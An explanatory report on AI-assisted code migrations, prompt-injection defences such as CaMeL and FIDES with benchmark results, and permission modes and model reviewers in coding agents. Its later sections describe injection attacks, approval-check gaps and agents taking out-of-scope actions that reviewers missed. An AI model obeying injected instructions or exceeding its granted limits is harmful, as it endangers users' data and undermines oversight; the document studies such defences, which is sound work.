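Developers rejected fewer than one in ten pull requests. Most of those they did not merge got no decision, although every one had been open for at least two months. The pipelines opened pull requests in a few large batches, but developers merged them at a steady pace. Developers were still merging C++ changes at the end of June. Producing changes faster would therefore have done little to speed up the migrations, because the owning teams still had to review, test and deploy each change. The migrations had no deadline, and the owning teams took on immediate work and risk for mostly long-term benefits.

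Even so, the system's developers estimate that a manual migration takes about two person-days for a C++ project and one or two for a Python package. By those estimates, the merged changes replaced more than 1,400 person-days of work, before subtracting the time spent building the pipelines and reviewing their output.

The merge count also understates the pipeline's effect. Developers rejected its Python pull requests in 51 repositories, but in 34 of these the owning team later completed the migration itself. Fourteen of the teams' own pull requests reused most of the pipeline's changes. Developers often started a new pull request because they had no permission to correct the pipeline's version. Bloomberg plans to give them that permission.

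Some of the 1,375 undecided changes were probably correct but went unmerged because the decision was left to the owning team. Spotify avoids much of this problem by merging routine changes automatically, which leaves the decision to automated tests instead of the owning team. Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* reports more than 2.5 million merged maintenance pull requests over several years, the vast majority with no person involved. Most of these predate the company's coding agent and came from fixed scripts. Gustavsson explained in the Anthropic interview that teams first had to build much better automated tests, because some had relied on reading every change themselves.

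### Why the merge rates do not isolate the division of work

The C++ campaign, in which the model only extracted data, had more than three times the merge rate of the Python campaign. Excluding undecided pull requests, developers merged 81% of the C++ changes and 33% of the Python ones. This gap does not by itself show that models should only extract data and leave the writing to templates.

But the campaigns differed in many other ways. The C++ projects resembled one another, so a correction for one often helped with the rest. The C++ campaign also started earlier, which gave teams more time to merge, and it had a part-time engineer to support reviews. Developers may also see a new build file as less risky than new packaging. The campaigns mainly used different models, and the prompts, rules and models all changed during the work. Corchero and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the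 length of the feedback loops, but they acknowledge that two campaigns are too few to separate the causes.

The length of the loop also doesn't depend on whether a model or a template writes the files. If a model had written the CMake files directly, the pipeline could still have built and tested every project before opening a pull request, and reviewers would have received much the same evidence that the change worked. To measure what extraction and templates contribute, Bloomberg would have to run both designs on the same C++ projects with the same checks.

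Williams and colleagues report a counterexample from the same company. Pomona's model wrote its changes itself, and developers merged 32 of the 39 (82%). The changes were fairly small, and the team had chosen to use the tool, started each run by hand and aimed for one pull request a day. Four of the seven rejected changes were duplicates, created when somebody ran the tool again before a colleague had reviewed the previous change. A model can evidently write changes that a team will merge, at least when the tasks are simple and the team wants the help.

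Merge rates also depend on the repository. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined performance fixes by coding agents. Repositories that had previously merged at most 40% of agents' pull requests accepted 33% of the fixes, while those that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. Better work in the second group may explain some of the difference, but rejection is a poor measure of quality. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) looked at 353 rejected pull requests from agents and found signs of technical failure in only 35.7%. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons, such as duplication or inactivity, and 33.1% had no visible reason.

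### A registry of fields at Microsoft

A pipeline can also divide the work within a single document. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a system that turns the log of an industrial shift into a structured report for the next crew, a compliance dashboard and the audit trail. In the prototype, a model wrote the whole report from the whole log in response to one prompt. Every output was valid JSON, but none had content in every required section. A crew member who opened a report with no pending tasks would not have known whether there were none or the model had left them out.

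The team listed every field of the report in a spreadsheet and checked whether its value already existed in the log. Over half the fields had values in the log, including times, entry numbers, the operator's descriptions and the severity the operator had assigned. Other fields needed interpretation, such as whether a problem was still active at the end of the shift. The team recorded the results in a registry that marks each field as one that code must copy or one that needs a model.

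The new pipeline follows the registry in four passes:

1. Code copies the fields that already have a value and arranges the events in order of time.
2. The model decides which section of the report each log entry belongs in and fills in only the fields marked for it. It attaches the entry's number to each answer.
3. Code matches the answers to the log by entry number and assembles the report.
4. The model links the report's conclusions to the entries that support them. Microsoft describes this pass as the newest and least validated.

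Suppose entry 17 records a vibrating pump with high severity. The model's task is only to classify the entry, and it returns "equipment fault", but it also returns a severity of "low". In the third pass, code builds the record from the original log and adds only the classification. The report still gives the severity as high, and the system logs the model's attempt to change it. The code that fills the copied fields never reads the model's answer, so nothing in the answer can change them.

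The model still decides the fields marked for it and where each entry appears. In the code that Microsoft published, each section contains only the entries that the model assigned to it. If the model assigned entry 17 to no section, the pump would be missing from all of them, though it would remain in the source records that the first pass preserves. The merge protects the recorded severity but does not ensure that the next crew will see it in the right place.

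On 15 synthetic shift logs, the first version of the new pipeline raised the share of reports with all required content from 0% to 47%. The remaining failures all came from shifts in which the operator had recorded no system conditions, which left some sections without content. The team changed the code to add an entry that states what the system examined and that it found nothing. This raised the share to 73% and then to 100%, and the result held when the team switched to another model. The copied fields matched the log in every test.

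The 100% measures completeness on the same logs the team had used to find the faults. It does not measure whether the model's answers were right, and the last fixes make one kind of error harder to notice. If the model overlooks a task in the handover notes and returns an empty list, code now fills the section with a statement that the system reviewed the notes and found no follow-up. The report passes the check, and the next crew has no reason to look for the task.

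## CaMeL and models that read untrusted text

Microsoft's summariser reads logs that a plant's own operators write. Many other agents read text from strangers, such as emails, web pages and bug reports. A stranger can write this text to change what the model does, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection. For example, an instruction hidden in an email may lead an assistant to forward private messages. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, traces the problem to models receiving the user's request and the email as a single sequence. Nobody has found a reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one part of the sequence while treating the rest only as data.

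Developers can train models to ignore such instructions, mark the untrusted passages, or filter them with another model. These defences make attacks less likely to succeed but do not rule them out. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites an earlier study in which attackers got past twelve recent defences by adapting to each one.

A safer design assumes that the model will sometimes obey instructions in untrusted text and limits what can happen when it does. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must have no way to trigger an action with harmful side effects. A model that reads such text should therefore not choose which actions to take.

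### Separating planning from reading

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. A "privileged" model takes the user's request and can use tools. A "quarantined" model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's results by name, such as "email-summary-1", and never sees their content.

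In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, pointed out a gap in this design. If the privileged model uses the quarantined model to find Bob's email address, text hidden in the source can make the quarantined model return somebody else's. The assistant then sends the email the user wanted, but to the wrong person. Their system, CaMeL, adds a record of where each value came from and rules that use this record.

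In CaMeL, the privileged model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a program for the whole task in a restricted form of Python before the system reads anything untrusted. The program can call the quarantined model as a function, for example to find an address in an email, and specifies the type of value the model must return.

An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. It tags every value with its sources and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). A value computed from other values inherits their tags. Before each tool call, a policy written as an ordinary Python function checks the tool, its arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call. Like the minimum approval level in the onboarding pipeline, the policy applies regardless of the model's reasoning.

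### Sending Bob a document

Willison reproduces an example from the CaMeL paper. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested in the last meeting, and adds that the meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the name of the document. The privileged model might write a program with five steps:

1. Find the notes of the last meeting.
2. Have the quarantined model extract Bob's email address from the notes.
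3. Have it extract the name of the document.
4. Fetch the document with that name from the drive.
5. Send the document to the address.

Suppose the policy requires the interpreter to ask the user before sending a document to anyone who doesn't already have permission to read it. The drive's records show that Bob has permission, so the interpreter sends him the document without asking.

Suppose somebody has tampered with the notes. If the new text contains an instruction to delete files, nothing happens, because the program has no step that deletes files. If the new text makes the quarantined model return an outsider's address, step 2 succeeds because the address has the right format. But at step 5, the interpreter stops and asks the user, because the outsider is not among the document's permitted readers.

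The text could also make the quarantined model return the name of a different document, perhaps an outdated contract that Bob is also allowed to read. The address is correct and Bob has permission, so the policy allows the call and Bob gets the wrong contract. CaMeL limits the damage to documents that Bob could already open, but it doesn't ensure that he gets the right one.

### Results on AgentDojo

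Researchers usually test these defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, office work and Slack messaging with attacks hidden in the data the agent reads. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL three times on each of the 16 banking tasks and compared it with their own agent, Randori. Their attack figures cover only the runs that finished.

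| System | Model | Tasks completed, of 48 | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policies | GPT-5.2 | 32 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL without policies | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL with policies | GPT-5.2 | 18 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL with policies | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori with policies | GPT-5.2 | 36 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori with policies | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 | 0 of 432 |

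Turning on the policies stopped the last few attacks but almost halved the number of completed tasks. Separating the two models is enough to stop most of the attacks on this benchmark. In 97 of the 144 pairs of task and attack, the attack needs a tool call that would never appear in a program for the user's task, so it fails even with the policies off. Only the other 47 pairs test whether the policies help.

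Garby and colleagues also discuss the two injections that succeeded in the CaMeL paper's evaluation. In one, the user asked the agent to make a payment by following instructions in a document, which the attacker had changed. CaMeL's developers consider this outside what the system is meant to prevent. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark's text matching counted the quotation as a successful attack.

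*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports a similar loss of usefulness when CaMeL was run on all four AgentDojo settings. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw completed 59 and let a few attacks through. SecureClaw's developers had to adapt CaMeL's released code to their test, which may have caused CaMeL to fail some tasks.

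In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) compared agents with and without CaMeL. They adapted AgentDojo so that one agent delegates parts of each task to others, and ran 949 attacks on every model and set-up. They used no policies.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in every agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
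| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, but it may still need the protection. The benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues note that in large tests, adaptive attackers have succeeded at least sometimes against every leading model tested. As with EVIDENT's clean record on 40 bugs, no successes in 949 attacks is still compatible with a true success rate of about 0.3%. At that rate, an attacker who sends 1,000 emails would have a 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of succeeding at least once.

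CaMeL reduces task completion less for stronger models. On a separate set of 112 industrial tasks, it lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, but by 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Tasks are harder under CaMeL partly because the privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's output without seeing any of that output. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore added a full description of the output format to every tool, which a developer has to do only once.

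CaMeL also uses more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, with GPT-4o, the median AgentDojo task took 2.82 times as many input tokens (the word fragments that models process) and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as with no defence. In tests for *ToolFence* (2026), CaMeL was much slower than defences that only filter text or change the prompt.

### What each pattern leaves to the model

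CaMeL is the strictest version of an idea that also has simpler forms. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns, which differ in what the model may choose and what a prompt injection can still change.

| Pattern | What the model may choose | What injected text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | An action from a fixed list, based on the request | Nothing through the results of actions, because the model never sees them |
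| Plan, then execute | A list of tool calls, fixed before it reads any results | The content passed to those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A restricted answer about each document, such as yes or no | The answer about the document that contains the text |
| Dual LLM | Tool calls that refer to untrusted values by name | The values |
| Code, then execute (CaMeL) | A whole program, with conditions and loops | The values, and which of the program's branches runs |
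| Context minimisation | A query based on the request, which the system then deletes | The query, but not the wording of the reply |

The last pattern deals with a hostile user. If a customer asks for a car price and tries to persuade the model to give a discount, the system turns the request into a database search and removes the customer's text before the model writes its reply.

A simple pattern is often enough. A customer-service assistant that only directs people to the right settings page can be an action selector, which needs no value tags. When an assistant must find this month's invoices among many files, map-reduce means a malicious file can at most get itself counted as an invoice, which a forged invoice could do anyway.

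The safety of patterns that pass restricted values between models depends on how tight the restriction is. For a coding agent, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest replacing untrusted documentation with a formal list of functions whose names have at most 30 characters. Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubts that this is safe, since even a short name can contain a misleading phrase.

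### Policies outside the model

A policy engine is a program that checks tool calls against written rules. CaMeL's policies also use the values' tags, but a policy engine can work without them. According to *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), Progent applies symbolic rules to the name and arguments of each tool call and enforces them with a deterministic check. In the SecureClaw tests, Progent completed 59 ordinary tasks, twice as many as CaMeL, but at least 20 of the 629 attacks against it succeeded.

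Microsoft's decision record *ADR 0004* (March 2026) concerns a toolkit that checks agents' actions before they run. The record bars language models from taking part in allowing or denying an action. This makes decisions repeatable, so engineers can test the rules and explain a decision afterwards. Microsoft says that checking a rule takes less than a millisecond, while a model-based guard adds tens to hundreds of milliseconds and may vary in its answers. A fixed check also keeps working if an outside model service fails.

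Another reason, which is not in the record, is that a model checking a tool call has to read the call's arguments, which may contain the injected text.

Microsoft accepts that fixed rules cannot weigh the nuances of free text. People can do that when they draft policies or review a trial in which the rules record violations without blocking anything. *AI Is Not Your Policy Engine (And That's a Good Thing)* also recommends checking what data a user is allowed to see before sending any of it to the model, because a model cannot reveal a document it never received.

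The CaMeL paper concedes that users must still write and maintain the policies, and that frequent requests for approval may lead them to approve everything. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, finds access rules hard to get right himself and is nervous about any design that expects ordinary users to get them right.

Strict policies also block useful work. Garby and colleagues cite TypeGuard, another agent with enforced policies, which completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without its policies and 8 with them. TypeGuard's developers concluded that many of the tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit".

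CaMeL checks a policy only when the program reaches the tool call, so a long task can fail at its last step. CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program before it runs. For example, a security team may require approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. If some path through the program leads to the disconnection without approval, CaMeLoT describes that path to the privileged model, which can then add the missing step. The check treats loops cautiously and may reject some safe programs.

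CaMeLoT can also use a model to turn the user's request into formal requirements. Code rejects requirements that are malformed or name a tool that does not exist, but it cannot detect when the model has left one out. Such an omission does not weaken the written policies, because the requirements only add to them. If a model drafted the policies and nobody reviewed them, the model would hold revision authority over every later tool call.

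### Where the record of sources breaks

The policies depend on correct tags, and Garby and colleagues found cases in which CaMeL's tags are wrong. Suppose a program sets a variable to "yes" and changes it to "no" if a secret account balance is below 1,000. Otherwise, the program leaves the variable alone, so the interpreter still treats it as public even though "yes" reveals that the balance is at least 1,000. Computer scientists have known of this problem since the 1970s. CaMeL also restarts failed programs from a loop outside the interpreter, where nothing tracks what an error message reveals.

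Randori runs in a small programming language that Garby and colleagues designed so that every step carries the tags along. Their computer-checked proofs show that secret values cannot influence public outputs in any program in this language, apart from what an observer can learn from whether the program finishes. The proofs cover the interpreter that actually calls the model, but they assume that the developer has tagged the sources correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool.

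Tags can also be lost when one agent passes data to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents that all used CaMeL. A coordinating agent got applicants' details from a database agent and had a notification agent send a summary to a colleague. The coordinator put the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request. An instruction planted in the database therefore reached a privileged model, and the system also emailed the details to an outsider.

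The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into an instruction and a set of named values. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text derived from a tool's output, and the receiving agent's privileged model sees only the names of the values. Multi-CaMeL stopped all the attacks tested. It lowered task completion by a further 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

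### Tasks whose steps depend on the text

If a user asks an assistant to complete everything on today's to-do list, nobody can write the full program before reading the list. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies on a request to read a file and follow its instructions, the privileged model sometimes wrote a program that had a branch for every tool and used the file's contents to choose among them. The file's contents therefore determined the actions, so an injection succeeded even though the interpreter followed the program exactly.

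*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that instead plans one step at a time. FIDES hides untrusted results from the planning model, but the model can retrieve one. From then on, the system treats the model's decisions as untrusted, and the policy blocks consequential actions. The agent can therefore read the to-do list and report on it, but cannot carry out the items without further permission.

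Planning in steps can use many tokens. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted both systems to agents that operate a computer through its screen. CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, while FIDES used 29.6 times as many because it sent the full history to the planning model at every step.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) extends FIDES by giving the planning model the policies and letting it ask the user to vouch for a piece of text. If an email lists ten things to do, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. On AgentDojo with o4-mini, the extended system needed about 19 approvals for the tasks it completed, compared with about 37 for FIDES, but it completed slightly fewer tasks (73%, compared with 76% for FIDES). With o3-mini, it completed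 59% of tasks without any approval, compared with 50% for FIDES.

A single approval for several actions saves time, but a user who overlooks one hidden instruction in the email could release several harmful actions. Dongol analyses an agent whose user approves a reply, but the approval permits whatever message the agent sends next. An injected instruction can make the agent use up that approval by sending private data. If the approval covers only the exact text of the reply, the private data stays protected, except that an observer who can time the messages may learn whether the data matches the reply.

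In Randori, the privileged model itself can declare in its program that it will trust a certain source, before the system reads that source. With MiMo-v2.5, this raised completed tasks from 26 to 31 of 48. It also made Randori's only two failures possible. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill according to a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Without the declaration, the system would have blocked the attack but would also have refused to pay from a genuine file.

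### Wrong values of the right type

Restricting the type of a value limits how much an injection can change. FIDES ranks types by how much information they can carry, from yes-or-no answers to choices from a list to free text. A policy may then let a consequential action use a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted source, because the source can influence only one bit.

A model limited to a one-bit answer can still control an important decision. If a program uses a model to check whether a supplier has confirmed its new bank details, a false "yes" may release a large payment. A program that branches on ten independent yes-or-no answers can have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different outcomes, and a policy that judges each answer separately would not limit the total number of outcomes.

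Foerster and colleagues found that this weakness grows when an agent works on a screen. The privileged model can't see the screen, so it has to write branches for many situations in advance. Its programs contained about 40 branches on average, compared with fewer than four for AgentDojo tasks. A misleading web page could make the quarantined model return false information, and the program then took a branch meant for another situation. For example, it could click an advertisement as if it were a cookie notice. Comparing the screen with the page's underlying code stopped some of these attacks, but neither this nor asking a second model stopped them reliably.

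The additional branches did not fully make up for planning without seeing the screen. Even when Foerster and colleagues gave the system five attempts at each task, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating the screen, it solved only 57% of the tasks that the same model had solved without the separation. It solved 28% on the first attempt.

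## Permission modes in Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI

Like Microsoft's FIDES, coding agents usually plan one step at a time. To fix a failing test, for example, an agent has to read the error message before choosing which file to change. The user picks a permission mode, which determines whether an action runs immediately or first needs approval from a person or a second model.

Codex's permission modes combine two controls, a sandbox and an approval policy. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the operating system enforces the sandbox, which limits what the agent can touch, typically to the current workspace (the project's folder). The approval policy determines when the agent has to stop and ask for permission.

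| Mode | Runs at once | Needs a person | Needs a second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Ask for approval | Edits and routine commands in the workspace | Internet access and anything outside the workspace | Nothing |
| Codex, Approve for me | The same | Very little | What Ask sends to a person |
| Codex, Full Access | Nearly everything | Nothing | Nothing |
| Claude Code, Accept Edits | File edits and a few file commands in the project | Other commands | Nothing |
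| Claude Code, auto | Reading files, and edits in the project | Work that the model keeps blocking | Most other actions, including shell commands |

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the second Codex mode as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox and the list of actions that need approval stay the same.

The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that a project's own settings file cannot switch a session into auto mode or into the mode that skips permission checks, so someone who publishes a repository can't loosen the checks for the people who open it. According to Anthropic, users can also write rules that block an action in every mode.

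### Who can bring about an outcome

The settings show how an agent is supposed to work, but an action that needs approval in one form may not need it in another. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts from outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace, and works out which principals can cause each one. The principals are the user, the main agent (the "assistant"), any agents it starts, and any model that reviews its requests.

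A group of principals is sufficient for an outcome if the system's rules let its members achieve that outcome without anyone else. A sufficient group is minimal if removing any member would make it insufficient. Chen and colleagues measure how many parties a task does need, whereas separation of duty prescribes how many it should need.

They illustrate this with a bank that owes a client compensation. In system A, the case handler has no access to payments, so no group can pay the client. In system B, the handler can pay directly, so the only minimal group is the handler alone. In system C, the handler can only request a payment and a payment reviewer can only approve one, so the only minimal group consists of both.

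Three measures summarise these groups over a fixed list of outcomes. For an outcome x, let m(x) be the size of the smallest group that can achieve it. For a principal p, let d(p, x) be the size of the smallest minimal group that includes p.

- System authority, v = (number of achievable outcomes) / (number of outcomes on the list)
- Authority separation, m̄ = (sum of m(x) over the achievable outcomes) / (number of achievable outcomes)
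- Principal authority, a(p) = (sum of 1/d(p, x) over all outcomes) / (number of outcomes on the list)

An outcome adds nothing to a(p) if p belongs to none of its minimal groups. If the payment is the only outcome on the list, the three banks compare as follows.

| System | System authority | Authority separation | Handler's score | Reviewer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | Undefined | 0 | No reviewer |
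| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | No reviewer |
| C | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Systems B and C can do the same thing, but in C nobody can do it alone.

### What Full Access changes in Codex

Chen and colleagues compiled a list of 599 outcomes, ranging from reading a credentials file to deploying an application, and defined success for each. A deployment, for example, succeeds only if the running application changes. They then studied the source code of Codex, OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI and ran controlled tests to find the minimal groups in 13 configurations. Their results list Codex's "Approve for me" mode as Auto.

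| Configuration | One principal | Two | Three | Not achievable | Separation | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Ask or Auto | 318 | 279 | 0 | 2 | 1.467 | 0.764 |
| Codex Full Access | 599 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode Build or Plan | 537 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
| Gemini Default | 79 | 473 | 0 | 47 | 1.857 | 0.527 |
| Gemini Default, model reviewer | 11 | 68 | 473 | 47 | 2.837 | 0.338 |
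| Gemini Yolo | 545 | 7 | 0 | 47 | 1.013 | 0.916 |
| Gemini Yolo, model reviewer | 11 | 534 | 7 | 47 | 1.993 | 0.468 |
| Gemini Plan | 69 | 7 | 0 | 523 | 1.092 | 0.121 |

In Ask mode, the assistant can achieve 318 outcomes alone, which count 1 each, and 279 together with the user, which count 1/2 each. Its score is

(318 + 279/2) / 599 = 0.764.

The user's score is (279/2) / 599, or 0.233, because the user contributes only by approving.

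Full Access adds only two outcomes to those the agent can achieve, a password change and the activation of a group membership, both through a session that is already open. But it raises the share of the list that the agent can achieve alone from 53% to 100%, so the user gives up a say over 279 outcomes.

Auto mode has the same counts as Ask mode, but a reviewing model replaces the user. Unlike the user in this analysis, the reviewer can also run its own commands. Codex gives it a read-only profile, yet Chen and colleagues found that it could achieve 134 outcomes alone. Most of these only involved reading information, but 27 changed something other than an ordinary file's contents, such as the state of an open terminal or an unfinished database transaction. The reviewer's score is therefore (134 + 279/2) / 599, or 0.457, about twice the user's score in Ask mode.

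### Two modes called Plan

OpenCode and Gemini CLI each have a mode called Plan, meant for working out a change before making it. OpenCode's version removes the assistant's usual tool for editing files, but the assistant can still edit them by running shell commands. It can also hand work to other agents that have shell access. Plan and Build, the normal working mode, therefore allow the same 537 outcomes, each by a single principal, and the user's score is zero in both.

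Plan mode in Gemini CLI removes the shell. This reduces the number of achievable outcomes from 552 in the other modes to 76, because most of the 552 required the shell. A user who learned in Gemini CLI that Plan is safe would be wrong to assume the same in OpenCode.

A control has no effect on authority if another route leads to the same outcome with the same participants. Chen and colleagues found that the assistant in Codex and OpenCode could carry out some operations by routes that the approval check did not examine. They reported these gaps to both projects in September 2026.

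The consequences depended on the sandbox. Codex normally asks for approval before it runs certain deletion commands, but in Ask and Auto the assistant could complete five test deletions inside the workspace without approval. The sandbox blocked three deletions outside the workspace, so the assistant needed the reviewer's agreement for those. OpenCode has no such sandbox around its shell, and the assistant could delete a file outside the workspace without the user's approval. A sandbox limits what any command can reach, including commands that an approval check misses because their form is unfamiliar.

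### Copying and dividing authority

Adding an agent to a system adds a check only if that agent's agreement is necessary. If the bank in system B hires a second case handler who can also pay clients directly, both handlers score 1, and either can make a wrong payment alone. Chen and colleagues call this authority replication. Adding a payment reviewer whose approval is required lowers the handler's score to 1/2, which they call separation.

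Agents that the Codex assistant starts are copies in this sense. They inherit its permissions, so each has the same score as the assistant, 0.764 in Ask and Auto and 1.000 in Full Access. OpenCode's Explore agent is for searching code, but it has shell access and can achieve all 537 outcomes alone. Gemini's Investigator is a more limited copy. It can achieve only outcomes that involve reading with built-in tools, and its score is 0.115.

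Gemini CLI's optional model reviewer divides authority between the assistant and the reviewer. In Yolo mode, which seldom prompts the user, adding the reviewer lowers the assistant's score from 0.916 to 0.468. The same 552 outcomes remain possible, but all except 11 now need the reviewer's approval. In Default mode, the reviewer must approve as well as the user, so 473 outcomes need three principals (the assistant, the user and the reviewer).

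Suppose each of ten agents has an independent 1% chance of attempting a harmful deletion during a task. If the agents can delete files without approval, the chance of at least one harmful deletion is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. If a reviewer must approve every deletion and misses one harmful deletion in five, the chance falls to 1 − 0.998¹⁰, or about 2%.

Delegation can also weaken a reviewer. A second agent may treat a delegated task as its user's request, as the notification agent did under CaMeL, and a reviewer that sees only the second agent's session may then assume that the user wanted the task done. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes a check for this. The reviewing model examines the task when the main agent delegates it and can refuse it. When the results come back, the reviewing model examines the second agent's actions again but can only attach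 a warning.

### What the scores leave out

Chen and colleagues count possible outcomes without measuring how often each one happens or how much harm it does. Every outcome has the same weight, so reading a login record counts as much as deploying software. An organisation that weighted the outcomes by harm might rank the modes differently.

The counts also depend on whether the researchers found every route. If they missed one, more outcomes may be achievable, fewer participants may be required, and the scores of individual principals could rise or fall. The results apply to particular versions of the three products from August 2026, and a single update could open or close a route.

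Existing logins count as part of the environment. A person whose saved credentials the agent uses is not a participant, even though the outside service may record the action under their name.

The most serious omission is the quality of review. A reviewer counts as a full participant whether it examines every request or approves all of them, and a model counts the same as a person. Ask and Auto therefore have the same separation, 1.467, although a person and a model may make very different mistakes. To choose between them, a user also needs to know how often each kind of reviewer is wrong.

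### How often the model reviewer is wrong

Anthropic introduced auto mode partly because users were accepting 93% of permission prompts, a sign that many had stopped reading them. In auto mode, reading files and editing files inside the project need no review. Most other actions go to a classifier, a model that labels each one "allow" or "block". The classifier is given the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which could mislead it, or the results of earlier commands, which could contain injected instructions.

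The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the action and may allow it. Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by staff's agents | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | Action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
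| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the needless blocks but also releases some actions that the first stage had rightly stopped. If one action in 1,000 goes too far, Anthropic's figures imply that the second stage would prevent nearly 800 needless blocks for each additional such action it releases. A needless block usually leads to one retry, since the agent receives the reason and looks for another way. The trade-off may therefore be acceptable in an ordinary project but not on a production database.

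The 17% comes from 52 cases and is compatible with a true rate between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not agreed to let it overwrite the branch's history.

OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count of 10,000 Codex actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. A reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. On artificial test cases, it denied 90.3% of actions that went too far and 99.3% of those caused by certain prompt injections. Trębacz and colleagues warn that people could still mislead the reviewer and that it offers no deterministic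 guarantee.

### When the user has not stated the limits

Independent tests with vaguer requests found far more misses. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the goal was clear but its limits were not, such as a request to clean up old files that didn't say whose. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond the intended limits. More than a third of the actions that changed something never reached the classifier, because the agent made them by editing files inside the project instead of running commands. Among the actions it did judge, the classifier missed 70.3% of those it should have blocked.

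In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same tasks in November with newer versions of three products. The reviewing models approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions in Claude Code (13 of 24), 93% in Codex (78 of 84) and 80% in Qwen Code (28 of 35). They also blocked between 10% and 37% of the in-scope actions.

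Many of these errors came from missing information rather than bad judgement. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule that made them out of scope appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. The reviewers had to guess it, just as the model in the onboarding pipeline had to guess the company's approval policy. When Yang and colleagues added one sentence stating the missing limits, such as whose files the agent may delete, the miss rates on the same actions fell to between 8% and 26%, and needless blocks fell too. In 384 new runs with the limits stated, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions.

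Without the limits, using a stronger reviewing model did not reliably reduce misses. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

Once the limits were stated, information about the target became important. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, and the owner's name may appear only in the result of an earlier command. In a test with several models, reviewers that could not see such results missed 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations, while those that could see them missed 4%. Anthropic hides these results from its classifier to protect it from injected text, but this also removes information that helps identify out-of-scope actions.

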